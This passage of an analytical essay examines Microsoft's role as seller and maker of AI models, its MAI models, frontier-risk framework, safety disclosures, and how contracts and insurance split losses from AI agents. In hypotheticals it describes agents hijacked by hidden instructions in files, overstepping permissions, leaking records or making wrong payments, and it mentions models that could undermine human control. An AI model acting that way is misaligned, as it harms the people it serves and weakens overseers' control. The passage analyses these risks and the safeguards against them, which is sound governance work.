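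The cutoff also exposes a limit to Nadella's plan to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". A deployer with good controls can stop a model at any time, but it can't keep one running if the maker or a government wants it stopped. In June, officials in Washington had the strongest brake, and they used it on every customer at once, regardless of what any agent was doing at the time.

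### Selling the models and warning about them

Nadella has told businesses not to rely on assurances from model makers, while Microsoft owns shares in two of them, rents them computers and sells their models. He didn't mention these financial ties, and his essay gives no advice about OpenAI or Anthropic in particular. But customers deciding how much weight to give his warning ought to know about them.

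Microsoft may go easy on its suppliers because bad news about OpenAI could lower the value of a stake worth $135 billion and endanger cloud orders worth twice that. This financial interest might explain why Nadella wrote about models in general and left out the summer's break-ins, which would have been his best examples. It doesn't explain why he wrote the essay at all, since a company anxious to protect its suppliers' reputations would not tell customers to treat those suppliers' products as if an attacker might control them.

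Microsoft may gain more from distrust. If every model is a potential insider risk, and none deserves much more trust than another, then models become interchangeable and the valuable product is the system that controls them, which Microsoft sells. In *Satya Nadella Has Seen That the Frontier Model Story Is Becoming Untenable*, unhypedai made a similar point about the June essay, in which Nadella urged companies to build their own knowledge into AI instead of just renting a model. The writer agreed with much of it but thought Nadella was also "protecting Microsoft’s role" as the place where businesses keep their records and manage their AI. The October essay fits this explanation even better, since Microsoft announced new controls for agents nine days later.

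Nadella has been fairly open about the strategy. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, he said Microsoft had a shot at being "a trusted purveyor of a platform" and wanted to move attention away from any one frontier model. A commercial motive doesn't make the advice wrong, because the threat is real, as Hugging Face discovered.

Microsoft's defenders could add that the company has less to lose by being honest about each model because it sells several. If a customer gives up Claude because of its failures and moves to GPT, Microsoft keeps the customer. Anthropic would lose the sale, so it has more reason to play the failures down. Berry made the commercial part of this argument to Foley, saying that Microsoft can pick the best models to offer, while OpenAI has to be the best to attract cloud companies.

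This defence is reasonable only if Microsoft doesn't mind which model a customer picks. Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI and has put at most $5 billion into Anthropic under their 2025 agreement. It also receives part of OpenAI's revenue, at least until the payments reach their cap, and no longer pays OpenAI a share when it resells OpenAI's products, so it probably earns more when a customer chooses GPT. Microsoft has its own models to sell as well. Because it offers several brands, it could criticise one of them by name with little risk, but the essay lacks that kind of candour.

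Microsoft's handling of Fable 5 is a better guide to its candor with customers than the essay is. *What Made Microsoft Restrict Claude Fable 5 For Its Own Employees?* cites a 10 June report in The Verge that the model was missing from the version of GitHub Copilot used by Microsoft staff. The company had told employees that its lawyers were still studying Anthropic's data retention. Anthropic could keep some flagged material for up to two years. Meanwhile, Microsoft was selling the model to GitHub Copilot and Foundry customers.

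This was not improper. Microsoft's staff handle other companies' confidential data, so it had reason to be stricter than many of its customers, and GitHub had stated the 30-day rule prominently and left the model off by default. By Nadella's reasoning, each organisation should decide for itself whether to use the model. But a customer's administrator would surely have wanted to know that Microsoft's lawyers had not yet accepted the terms on the screen. GitHub's announcement did not mention this, so customers could learn about it only from the press.

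Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have responded publicly to Nadella's argument. Constantin names only Musk and Suleyman as responding to the October post, and Suleyman works for Nadella. OpenAI and Anthropic had little to gain from a dispute with Microsoft, which owns shares in both, rents them computing capacity and distributes their models. Both had also just admitted to incidents that supported Nadella's argument.

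Microsoft could do more than either of them to show that a seller of several models can be frank. It sees GPT and Claude doing the same office work for many of the same customers, so it could publish how often each one follows hidden instructions, oversteps its permissions or has to be stopped. The insurer can't collect those figures, and neither model maker can collect them for its rival.

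## The MAI models, where Microsoft is the model maker

When Copilot uses one of Microsoft's own MAI models, Microsoft is what Nadella's essay calls the "model provider". By his argument, Microsoft's assurances don't relieve a customer of responsibility either.

### From the Build conference to Excel

Microsoft unveiled seven MAI models at its Build conference in June 2026, including image, voice and transcription systems and the company's first reasoning model (Stan, 2026, *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*). The reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, works through a problem in text before it answers. Microsoft AI's (2026) technical report describes it as competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a wide range of benchmarks. In Microsoft's own tests, it did best at mathematics and trailed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek on graduate-level science and agentic coding (*microsoft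 strikes out on its own*). So it was a good model at launch but not one of the most capable. Nadella's advice still applies, because a weaker model can also forward the wrong file and may be easier to fool.

Seven more models followed on 17 November. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) promotes them largely on cost. Microsoft AI says MAI Code 2, for programming, reaches 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price. MAI Cyber 2 Flash, for defending software, beats GPT-6 Astra on one cybersecurity benchmark at less than 2% of the cost per task. Microsoft AI is aiming at customers who want to run agents around the clock, who will have the most use for an emergency brake.

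Microsoft has also begun to replace outside models in its own products. In July 2026 MAI models were handling tens of thousands of prompts a week in Excel and Outlook, which had previously relied more on OpenAI and Anthropic, according to IT之家's *微软自研AI模型MAI开始接手Office应用 逐步替代OpenAI和Anthropic* (2026), citing Bloomberg. That was a small share of the AI use in Microsoft's work products. Stan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic handled most Copilot traffic, while MAI took over tasks where cost or the location of data favoured it. The change also reached GitHub Copilot, and Sunil gives cost as the reason in *Microsoft replaces OpenAI, Anthropic models with its own AI in Excel, Outlook* (2026). Copilot Chat and PowerPoint were next, according to *Microsoft remplace les modèles d'OpenAI et d'Anthropic au sein de GitHub Copilot*. These reports predate the November models, so MAI's share may have grown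 since.

By October, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Copilot had a router, a program that sends each task to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft. The insurer's office assistant might therefore use GPT for one letter and an MAI model for the next. Different companies would have tested the two models, and the claims handler might not notice the switch.

### One company in three roles

Suppose hidden text in a claim file tricks an assistant running on an MAI model into forwarding medical records. Microsoft is the model maker, the host and the application builder, so it can read the harness's logs, search the training data for similar examples, retrain the model and add a confirmation step without asking another company for help. The incident would also be easier to explain to the claimant, because one company would hold nearly all the records. If the model were Claude, Microsoft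 would depend on Anthropic for the training data and the retraining.

Microsoft emphasizes this control. It says it trained MAI-Thinking-1 without distilling other companies' frontier models, that is, without training it on their outputs, and that it did the evaluation and safety work on its own infrastructure. This helps with Nadella's principle of model diversity, because a model distilled from GPT could pick up GPT's weaknesses and would then be a poor choice for checking GPT's work. MAI-Thinking-1 should be better at this, though perhaps not by much. Microsoft AI's *MAI Thinking 1 Data Summary* lists public, purchased and crawled web data, and other makers probably train on much of the same text.

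When Microsoft puts Claude into Copilot, Anthropic tests the model and Microsoft tests the product, and neither wants to take the blame for the other's mistake. With an MAI model, Microsoft does both jobs, so the customer loses a second company with its own reasons to look for faults. Microsoft also saves money whenever it finds its own model good enough. IT之家 quotes Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, as saying in June that Microsoft paid Anthropic a great deal and aimed to reduce that cost and eventually eliminate it. Microsoft's *MAI-Thinking-1*, the model's page in the Foundry catalogue, lists "no third-party dependencies" as a benefit. That helps customers who want a single bill and support line, but those who want a second opinion on the model will have to look elsewhere.

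Nadella's principle of independent auditability doesn't quite cover this, because it limits what a single model may control but doesn't limit companies. Microsoft could comply by having ordinary software write the log and a GPT model review what the MAI model did, but it would still control both the behaviour and the evidence. Nadella's reason for the principle is that nobody should have to trust a faulty system's account of its own faults. This applies to companies too, though less strongly, because a company has employees who can object, a reputation to protect and regulators to answer to.

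A flaw in Copilot shows how this can affect customers, although Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) doesn't connect it with any MAI model. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving an entry in the Unified Audit Log, Microsoft 365's central record of user and administrator activity. A second, more detailed set of Microsoft logs did capture the activity. Microsoft analysed more than 90 million entries, found no evidence that anyone had harmed a customer, and repaired the audit log. The second set of logs was a good precaution of the kind Nadella recommends, but a customer with only the audit log could not have found these entries or checked Microsoft's conclusion.

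Microsoft can also have model diversity when its customer does not. On an earnings call in July, Nadella argued that businesses need a choice of models, which he called "an input" (Millward (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*). The router gives Microsoft that choice. But if it sends a claim decision to one model and nothing else reviews the result, the decision depends on that model alone, which the essay warns against. Having one MAI model check another would satisfy the essay's wording, but the two would share a maker and probably much of their training. The insurer would do better to have a different maker's model check its largest payments and to keep a copy of the logs outside Microsoft's systems.

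### How Microsoft decides whether a model is too dangerous

Before it releases a very capable model, Microsoft is meant to follow its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it revised in February 2026. The framework grew out of voluntary commitments that Microsoft and 15 other AI companies made in May 2024. It covers threats to national security and large-scale threats to public safety, so it doesn't apply to a badly written claims letter.

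Microsoft tracks five dangerous capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; advanced autonomy; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. It starts by screening models on benchmarks of six general abilities, including scientific reasoning, software engineering, and planning with tools, rather than testing every model directly for the dangerous capabilities. The theory is that a model needs such general abilities before it can have the dangerous ones. The benchmarks must be hard enough that the best models typically score below 70%. Microsoft runs this screening during and after the main training, after the later training stages, before release, and at least every six months after that.

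A model that shows frontier abilities gets a deeper assessment. Testers try to draw out the most it can do, for example by training it further on the dangerous task or connecting it to the best available tools, as a determined attacker might. They also consider how much help it gives beyond existing tools, including open-weight models. This comparison is sensible, but it means the same model could get a milder rating a year later simply because other companies had released something equally dangerous.

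The assessment rates the model low, medium, high or critical on each capability. For autonomy, a model rated medium can do software tasks that would take a person a few hours but needs help when something complicated goes wrong. One rated high can do several days' worth of general work, or nearly all coding at an expert's level. One rated critical could fully automate AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour. For cyberattacks, a model reaches the high level when it gives someone of low to medium skill "meaningful uplift" towards a highly disruptive attack. Microsoft describes these thresholds as qualitative, and two careful testers could disagree about what counts as "meaningful".

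Microsoft may release a model rated low or medium with its ordinary safeguards. If a model is rated high or critical, Microsoft must add safeguards and reassess it, and may release it only if the new rating is medium or below. If Microsoft can't reduce a risk far enough, it promises to pause development and deployment until it can.

The executive officers in charge of Microsoft's AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. They receive the test results and a recommendation from staff, who must argue that the safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that customers can use it securely. The officers also judge whether those staff made an honest effort to find out what the model can do. Internal auditors and the board oversee the process, and outside experts may run or review tests, but no outsider has a vote.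 The safety board that Microsoft once ran with OpenAI, by contrast, brought staff from both companies together to go over the same documents.

Two of the five capabilities, loss of control and harmful manipulation, have no risk levels. Microsoft says only that it is researching how to test models for them before release and how much risk to accept. This is understandable, since both are hard to measure. But Microsoft defines loss of control as a model undermining human control to the point where nobody can reliably direct it, modify it or shut it down, which would mean that Nadella's emergency brake had failed. Eight months before Nadella wrote that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model, Microsoft had no published threshold for a model that might prevent this.

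### What changed in a year

The first version, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), was stricter in some respects and narrower in others.

| | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked capabilities | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy | The same, plus loss of control and harmful manipulation |
| Which models Microsoft screens | Those it expected to have frontier abilities, and any that used more than 10^26 operations in pre-training | Those that count as frontier models under laws such as the EU AI Act, and heavily fine-tuned ones |
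| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | When the model's risks change materially |
| Review of the framework itself | Every six months | At least every twelve months |
| Automated monitoring of chains of thought | Given as an example of monitoring in use | Not mentioned |

In its Transparency Report, Microsoft says that the revision did not reflect shifts in operational policy. The two new capabilities and fuller rules for outside testing improve the written framework. But it is hard to see how dropping the fixed six-month deadline for repeating the deeper assessment leaves policy unchanged, even though the lighter screening continues every six months. The last row is also awkward, because Nadella now calls legible chains of thought non-negotiable. The framework no longer says that Microsoft monitors them, although it may well still do so.

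The change in scope matters for a model like MAI-Thinking-1. According to its catalogue page, it has one trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion of them at a time. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed for pre-training as 6 × active parameters × tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads. To reach the old compute trigger of 10^26 operations, Microsoft would have needed 10^26 ÷ (6 × 35 billion), or about 476 trillion tokens, which is an implausible amount of text. The model would therefore almost certainly have fallen below that trigger, although Microsoft could have screened it because of its expected abilities. Under the new version, whether the model is covered depends on how the laws define a frontier model.

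Microsoft promises to publish the risk rating of models that go through the process. Its account of MAI-Thinking-1 in the Transparency Report gives no rating, perhaps because the model didn't qualify for one. A rating would be useful for the November models too. If MAI Cyber 2 Flash is better than GPT-6 Astra at finding weaknesses in software, it could help attackers as well as defenders, but the announcement gives only its benchmark result and cost.

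The framework governs Microsoft's own frontier models. It applies to another company's model only if Microsoft fine-tunes it with more than a third of the computing used to train the original, and few businesses would fine-tune a frontier model that heavily. It therefore doesn't cover models that Microsoft only hosts, such as Claude on Foundry, or unmodified GPT models in Copilot, so in July it did not apply to the models handling most Copilot traffic. For those models, customers depend on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own frameworks and on Microsoft's review of the finished product.

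### Microsoft's own division of responsibility

Microsoft carries out that product review under its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rules for all its AI work. It rewrote the Standard over the past year, and the new version comes closer than anything else Microsoft has published to explaining who "we" are, which Nadella leaves open. One part, the Developer Chapter, covers AI that Microsoft builds, divided into models, platform services and applications. The other, the Deployer Chapter, is new and covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft uses.

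| What Microsoft does | Example | Part of the Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a model | MAI-Thinking-1 | Developer Chapter, models |
| Runs a service on which customers build agents | Foundry Agent Service | Developer Chapter, platform services |
| Builds a product, on its own model or someone else's | Copilot Cowork | Developer Chapter, applications |
| Uses another company's finished application | A supplier's chatbot on a Microsoft website | Deployer Chapter |

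Each layer of the Developer Chapter has core requirements, starting with knowing what the technology is and where it will be used. Extra requirements apply to cases such as frontier models and agents. The third row matters most to the insurer. Under its own rules, Microsoft is the developer of any assistant it builds on Claude, and must find, measure and reduce that assistant's risks. Anthropic's tests don't fulfill those duties, so Microsoft's rules contain the same claim that Nadella makes about assurances.

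The Deployer Chapter reads much like advice for the insurer. Before Microsoft uses another company's application, its staff check the intended use against the developer's documentation and consider how people might misuse the application. They then plan for incidents and monitor the application after launch. Someone must be trained and able to override or halt it. Staff also report problems to the developer where appropriate. These reports would help with the gap described earlier, that makers don't know how customers use their models, but the duty to report binds only Microsoft.

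Under the Standard's Deployer Chapter, Microsoft's staff begin by reading what the developer has written about the application's uses and limits, while Nadella's essay begins by assuming that an attacker has already taken over the model. The two approaches are compatible, since a company can read the developer's documentation and still protect itself against a compromised model, but the Standard leaves more room for a good supplier to earn some trust. It also gives duties to both the supplier and the customer, while most of the essay's seven principles concern the organisation running the model.

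Microsoft states what it asks of its customers in documents for each product. On MAI-Thinking-1's catalogue page, it warns that it has not evaluated the model for fully autonomous agents that act on untrusted outside content without human oversight or controls in the harness. It also says that whoever builds the model into an application is responsible for the security boundary around any tool the model can use. Finally, it says the model should not be the sole basis for decisions with legal or financial consequences, which would rule out letting it settle insurance claims alone.

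These warnings are useful because they state what Microsoft hasn't tested, but they also put a large duty on the next company in the supply chain. For a Microsoft office assistant, that company is Microsoft itself. An insurer that buys bare access to MAI-Thinking-1 and writes its own harness becomes responsible for the whole security boundary, although only Microsoft can train the model to resist hidden instructions. Microsoft should still do that training, and nothing on the page says otherwise. But a customer who suffered a loss could expect Microsoft to cite the sentence about the security boundary.

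### What Microsoft publishes about its safety tests

Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card*, released with the model, gave buyers very little information. Six of its fields, including the acceptable use policy, state that the provider "has not supplied this information", although Microsoft was both the provider and the seller. For safety tests, the card refers readers to the technical report, which it describes as extensively detailed. In that report, Microsoft AI explains that it built internal safety benchmarks, combined training the model to refuse harmful requests with training it to be helpful, and had testers attack the model throughout its development. Nobody had published an independent evaluation when *microsoft strikes out on its own* appeared.

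Microsoft's later Transparency Report names harmful content, agentic risks and cyber misuse as the main risks the developers looked for in MAI-Thinking-1. Selected customers tried the model first, and a public preview followed in August 2026.

The report gives much more detail on the image models MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2. The team first tested MAI-Image-1 without any filters and found it could produce some harmful pictures. It then added filters for requests and for finished images, attacked the filtered version, strengthened it and tested it on a public benchmark. After a last round of testing on child safety, the team made the filters stricter, which also blocked some harmless pictures. For MAI-Image-2, reviewers checked more than 2,000 images by hand. Microsoft says they found "only a very small number" that might be harmful, but it doesn't give the number.

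Microsoft also tested how well its Copilot Cowork agent resisted hidden instructions and other attacks. It reports "a higher degree of resistance" but doesn't say higher than what. It does describe one safeguard precisely. Cowork needs the user's approval for every action that sends or modifies content, unless the user gave permission in the original request. Microsoft also reports that it reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI releases and more than 450 sensitive uses in the year to June 2026, but it doesn't say how many releases the reviews stopped. A deployer can learn a good deal from this about how Microsoft organises its checks, but not much about how often its products fail them.

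OpenAI and Anthropic usually give more detail about results. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), published 18 months before MAI-Thinking-1, covered safety evaluations, attacks by outside testers and tests under the company's own safety framework. Both companies have published risk results for later models, though not enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. They have also described their agents' break-ins at length, with dates and counts that Microsoft's case studies lack. The comparison is a little unfair to Microsoft, because its safety results are mostly in a technical report and OpenAI's are in a card made for the purpose, though a purchasing team is more likely to read the card.

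Outside testing could make up for some of this. Over the past year Microsoft worked with ten firms that test AI systems generally, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It has a memorandum of understanding with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates AI, and a collaboration agreement with the UK's AI Security Institute. Both agreements let evaluators with national security expertise examine Microsoft's models and systems, including by trying to misuse them or get past their safeguards.

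For MAI models, such tests could replace some of the scrutiny lost when Microsoft stops using an outside supplier. In its description of the agreements, Microsoft doesn't name any MAI model that the institutes have tested or give any results. It says the institutes give it feedback, but doesn't mention any duty for them to publish their findings or any power to hold back a release.

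## How contracts and insurance divide losses

The contract between the seller and the customer usually determines in advance how much the seller will pay if an agent does expensive damage. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft publish standard terms for businesses. Small customers accept these terms with a click, while large ones may be able to negotiate changes.

### The standard terms

The table draws on Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) and May 2025 main services agreement, and Microsoft's *For Online Services*, which covers Microsoft's cloud products generally. OpenAI replaced the May 2025 agreement with one dated 1 January 2026. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, the new agreement has the same limit on liability.

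| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | The service will broadly match its documentation; otherwise "as is" | "As is", with no promise of accuracy | Depends on the customer's licensing agreement; previews are "as-is" |
| Customer's duties | Oversee agents and answer for what they do | Check outputs, with human review where appropriate | Answer for any agent it creates |
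| Liability cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Depends on the licensing agreement |
| What the seller indemnifies | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| What the customer indemnifies | Claims about its own applications, its content or its misuse of the service | Claims about its inputs or its misuse of the service | Among others, claims from high-risk uses, without a cap |
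| Audit | A copy of the latest security audit, once a year | None in the main terms | None in the general terms |
| Notice that a model has misbehaved | None in the main terms | None in the main terms | None in the general terms |
| Notice of changes | If an update materially reduces what the service can do | 30 days for new terms, but none for a changed model | 12 months before Azure drops a service or major feature, with exceptions |

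Each company also has a separate data processing agreement, and European law requires a company that handles personal data for another to report data breaches. But an agent might pay the wrong claims without causing a data breach. The main terms would not require a maker to warn the insurer that the maker's model had begun misbehaving for other customers, the kind of disclosure Nadella asks for in his seventh principle.

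The assurances in system cards are mostly not part of these contracts. Anthropic lists the price page among the documents that make up its agreement, but not the system cards. OpenAI's warranty is a little more useful. If OpenAI's documentation said that an agent asks before making a payment, and the agent paid without asking, the customer could claim that OpenAI had broken its warranty. The customer would have no such claim if the agent asked first but proposed a payment to the wrong person.

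OpenAI asks the most of customers who use agents. They must give clear instructions, set suitable limits and review what the agents do. They are also responsible for the results, even though OpenAI may have trained the model, built the agent and run both. Microsoft's narrower clause makes customers responsible for agents they create with its tools, which wouldn't include a finished agent like Copilot Cowork. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) lists four revisions to this part of the terms between May and November, mostly for clarity. Subscribers generally keep the terms that applied when they bought or renewed, so two customers may have different wording.

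Some standard rules could hinder the testing Nadella recommends. OpenAI forbids customers from bypassing its protective measures, and Microsoft forbids them from disrupting a service by evading its standing instructions. An insurer might hide instructions in invented claim files to see whether the assistant obeys them. This is similar to what the rules forbid, even though it is done for a good reason, so the insurer would be wise to get written permission first.

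The right to notice of changes is also weak. After OpenAI announces a material reduction in its service, the customer has five business days to decide whether to leave. The insurer could hardly repeat several hundred tests in that time. And a new model that was easier to fool might not count as a reduction, because it could still do everything the old one did.

Anthropic's standard terms allow it to suspend access when the law prohibits it from providing a service, and it accepts no liability for the consequences. Under those terms, customers who lost work when Fable 5 became unavailable in June would have had no claim against Anthropic.

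### What the indemnities cover

Suppose the insurer uses its assistant to make a brochure and a photographer sues, alleging that the brochure copies a photograph. If the insurer has met the conditions of the seller's indemnity, the seller defends the case and pays any damages. Anthropic's indemnity also covers claims about the data it used to train the model, which customers had no part in choosing.

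None of the three indemnities covers harm from an agent's actions. If the agent sends medical records to a stranger, pays the wrong person or deletes a database, the insurer can't use the indemnity to recover the loss from the model maker. Makers may have limited the indemnities this way because they choose the training data, while the deployer chooses what an agent can access. That distinction is partly fair, but the maker also influences whether the model follows instructions hidden in text.

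Even the copyright promise covers office assistants poorly. An insurer that connects a model to its own mail system and document store has combined the model with someone else's technology. Anthropic doesn't cover a claim to the extent that it arises from such a combination. OpenAI excludes output used in combination with other companies' products, whether or not the combination had anything to do with the claim.

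The conditions give customers a reason to be careful. OpenAI won't pay if the customer disabled or ignored a relevant safety feature. Microsoft's version, the Customer Copyright Commitment, bars customers from tampering with its filters and, in configurable products, requires them to add the protections it specifies. A seller could offer similar cover for agents, perhaps by paying for certain losses if the customer had kept containment in enforcement mode and required approval for payments. None of the three offers this in its standard terms.

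Customers can lose far more from the indemnities they give than they gain from the ones they receive. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the insurer has to cover OpenAI's costs if it writes its own harness for a GPT model and a claimant sues OpenAI over what the resulting application did. The cap doesn't apply to either side's indemnities, so the insurer's obligation has no upper limit. Anthropic asks customers to cover claims related to their inputs. A claimant's leaked medical file was an input, so Anthropic might try to invoke that clause, but it couldn't do so to the extent that the claim arose from Anthropic's own breach of contract or violation of the law.

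Microsoft's clause on high-risk use is harsher. It applies when a failure of the service could cause death, serious injury, or physical or environmental damage. A health insurer whose assistant handles requests for urgent operations might fall under it. If a failure delayed an operation and the patient sued Microsoft, the insurer would have to pay any damages Microsoft owed, along with its legal fees, even if the patient alleged that Microsoft had designed the service negligently.

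### Buying through a host

In the office-assistant example, the insurer has a contract with Microsoft but none with the model maker. Most businesses that use Claude in Microsoft 365 Copilot now have the same arrangement. In January, Microsoft's terms replaced Anthropic's for Claude in Copilot, and Microsoft extended its copyright commitment to Claude's output there.

The change makes things simpler for the insurer, because it can take every complaint to Microsoft, which can't refer it to Anthropic. But the insurer can no longer sue Anthropic for breach of contract, because they have no contract. It might still sue for negligence, which is usually harder when the loss is purely financial. Microsoft can presumably claim against Anthropic under their own agreement, but the insurer would benefit only if Microsoft had already agreed to pay the insurer.

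On Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft sells some models, including OpenAI's, under its own terms, so a business can build on GPT without a contract with OpenAI. Sridhar M (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, explained in February that Claude comes through Azure's marketplace. Customers accept Anthropic's terms, and Microsoft treats the model as a "Non-Microsoft Product", for which it takes no responsibility. Microsoft is not a party to the terms between the customer and such a product's publisher, even when the charge appears on a Microsoft bill.

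Customers who use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud also have terms with Anthropic. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, the company isn't responsible for the cloud platform. This division works if it is clear whether the model or the platform failed. If a model behaved badly only because of how the platform had formatted its instructions, each company could blame the other, and the customer would need logs from both to find the cause.

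### A $10 million loss

Suppose an agent causes $10 million of damage, and the customer has paid OpenAI or Anthropic $50,000 a month for at least a year. The cap is 12 months of fees, so the customer can recover at most $600,000 and bears at least $9.4 million of the loss.

The caps in the real terms produce that result, but other details can make it worse. The table shows how.

| Situation | Most the customer can recover | Least it must bear |
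|---|---|---|
| Pays $50,000 a month for at least a year | $600,000 | $9,400,000 |
| Pays $20,000 a month for a cheaper model | $240,000 | $9,760,000 |
| Has paid $50,000 a month for only three months | $150,000 | $9,850,000 |
| Uses an Anthropic beta service | $1,000 | $9,999,000 |
| Uses an OpenAI beta service, under the 2025 agreement | $0 | $10,000,000 |

Because the cap depends on the customer's spending, it is unrelated to the damage an agent can do. As models get cheaper, customers can recover less, even if their agents have the same access as before. New customers, who are probably the most likely to make mistakes setting up an agent, have the lowest caps.

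The beta rows matter because companies often release agent features as betas or previews. In November, Microsoft released a preview of a risk score that can restrict or stop an agent during a task. Microsoft provides previews "with all faults", so a customer that relied on the score as its emergency brake would probably have little claim against Microsoft if the score failed to trigger.

To recover even $600,000, the customer would have to show that the maker broke the contract or was otherwise legally at fault, for example through negligence. That is difficult when the maker sold the service "as is" and nobody can find the error in the model's weights. Both companies also exclude lost profits in most cases. If half of the $10 million was lost profit, the other half would still exceed the cap, so the exclusion would not lower the maximum recovery. But a customer that lost $500,000, all of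 it profit, could recover nothing even though its loss was below the cap.

A customer might not recover another $600,000 for a second incident in the same year, since both caps appear to limit the total. Disputes go to arbitration, which is usually private, so one customer learns little from another's case. Anthropic's customers also give up the right to join a class action, so if a fault in one model harmed thousands of businesses, each would have to bring its own claim.

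OpenAI's January 2026 terms lift the liability cap for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, according to ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026). Gross negligence generally means a very serious lapse, such as ignoring an obvious danger, rather than an ordinary mistake. A customer might argue that OpenAI was grossly negligent if its staff saw a model attack customers' systems and kept selling it unchanged. Anthropic's standard terms have no such exception, although the law may still prevent a company from limiting its liability for the worst conduct.

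Model makers have a reasonable case for capping their liability. They can't see what each customer has connected to a model, and a business paying $50,000 a month may have given its agent control of $500 million. Without a cap, makers would have to raise prices for everyone or refuse the riskiest customers. Liability limits were common in software contracts long before AI agents. But they make less sense when the product takes actions and only the seller can retrain it, because the seller then has some control over losses that the buyer pays for.

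### Who insures the other $9.4 million

The company in the example, itself an insurer, could also claim on its own insurance, but its existing policies may not cover losses caused by an agent. A general liability policy pays mainly when the business injures people, damages property or commits certain other wrongs, such as defamation in its advertising. A cyber policy typically pays for hacking and data breaches, but an agent that wrecks a database using its own permissions hasn't hacked anything. Nadella's comparison of agents with insiders is useful for security but doesn't help much with an insurance claim. A crime policy can cover theft by employees, but an agent isn't an employee and has no intent to steal.

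Older policies often did not mention AI, so policyholders could argue that they covered it. Insurers are now adding explicit exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US industry, began offering optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. A narrower one excludes only personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation. A third applies to a policyholder's products and finished work. Some insurers have written their own exclusions, such as the "absolute" AI exclusion that W. R. Berkley prepared for policies covering directors' decisions and professional mistakes.

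Because Verisk's exclusions are optional, two similar businesses can have different cover, and each has to check its policy at renewal. The exclusions matter less for some losses than the headlines suggested. If the $10 million consisted of mistaken payments, a general liability policy probably wouldn't have covered it anyway. A professional liability policy might have, so a broad exclusion there would matter more.

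Other companies sell insurance specifically for AI failures. The reinsurer Munich Re has offered cover for underperforming AI since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla introduced a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded to insure AI agents, ties its cover to an audit against its own safety standard. These insurers need evidence to set a price, so a deployer with good logs and test results should find it easier to buy cover.

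Suppose the customer has a policy that pays up to $5 million above a $250,000 deductible, the part of a loss that the customer pays first. After the maker pays $600,000, $9.4 million remains. The insurer pays its full $5 million, and the customer bears $4.4 million. If a loss this size has a 1% chance of happening each year, the insurer should expect to pay an average of $50,000 a year. It would charge more than that to cover its costs, profit and uncertainty about the 1%, which nobody has enough data to estimate well. These figures are invented, but they show that a customer with special insurance can still bear a large loss.

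After paying a claim, an insurer can usually take over the customer's right to recover money from whoever was at fault, which is called subrogation. Here it would recover nothing, because the insurer is bound by the same cap and the maker has already paid the maximum. The loss would therefore stay with deployers and their insurers, and deployers as a group would pay for it through their premiums.

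Insurers worry more that one fault will hit many policyholders at once. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of a $5 million claim in a year. If the failures are independent, the insurer should expect about ten claims, or $50 million, and the chance of more than 20 is well below 1%. Now suppose all 1,000 use the same model, and there is a 1% chance each year of a fault that hits them all. The average cost is still $50 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $5 billion in the other, which would bankrupt a company that had saved only a few years' premiums.

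Insurers limit their losses from any one fire by not insuring too many houses on the same street. To limit AI losses the same way, they would need to know which model each policyholder uses, and a business whose assistant chooses between models for each task may not know. Insurers can also set low coverage limits, exclude failures that affect many customers, or refuse to cover AI at all. Nadella's advice to use several models would also help, provided that businesses didn't all choose the same ones.

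### What large customers have negotiated

Large companies often negotiate their software contracts and commonly get a higher cap for particular losses, such as data breaches. If the customer in the example had a cap of three years' fees instead of one, it could recover $1.8 million of the $10 million and would still bear $8.2 million. To recover everything under a one-year cap, it would have to pay fees of about $833,000 a month.

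Little is public about the terms the largest AI customers have negotiated, because their contracts are usually confidential. The US government is a partial exception. Under a version of Anthropic's terms for federal buyers, a federal customer has to comply only with federal law in meeting its obligations under the data processing agreement. This concession is useful to a government agency, but it doesn't determine who pays for an AI agent's mistakes. The government's users still have to follow Anthropic's usage policy.

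Some businesses have negotiated promises from Anthropic not to retain their data. For models that Anthropic designates as "Covered Models", its service terms override those promises and let it keep the data for safety reviews. A customer that wants one of those models has to accept this or obtain a new exception.

Microsoft, one of the largest buyers of AI models, says its arrangement with Anthropic for Copilot includes "contractual safeguards", but it hasn't published their financial terms. If Claude copied someone's work in Copilot, Microsoft would defend a customer who had met its conditions, and Anthropic might or might not reimburse Microsoft. It isn't publicly known how the two companies would divide whatever Microsoft owed a customer if an agent did $10 million of damage.

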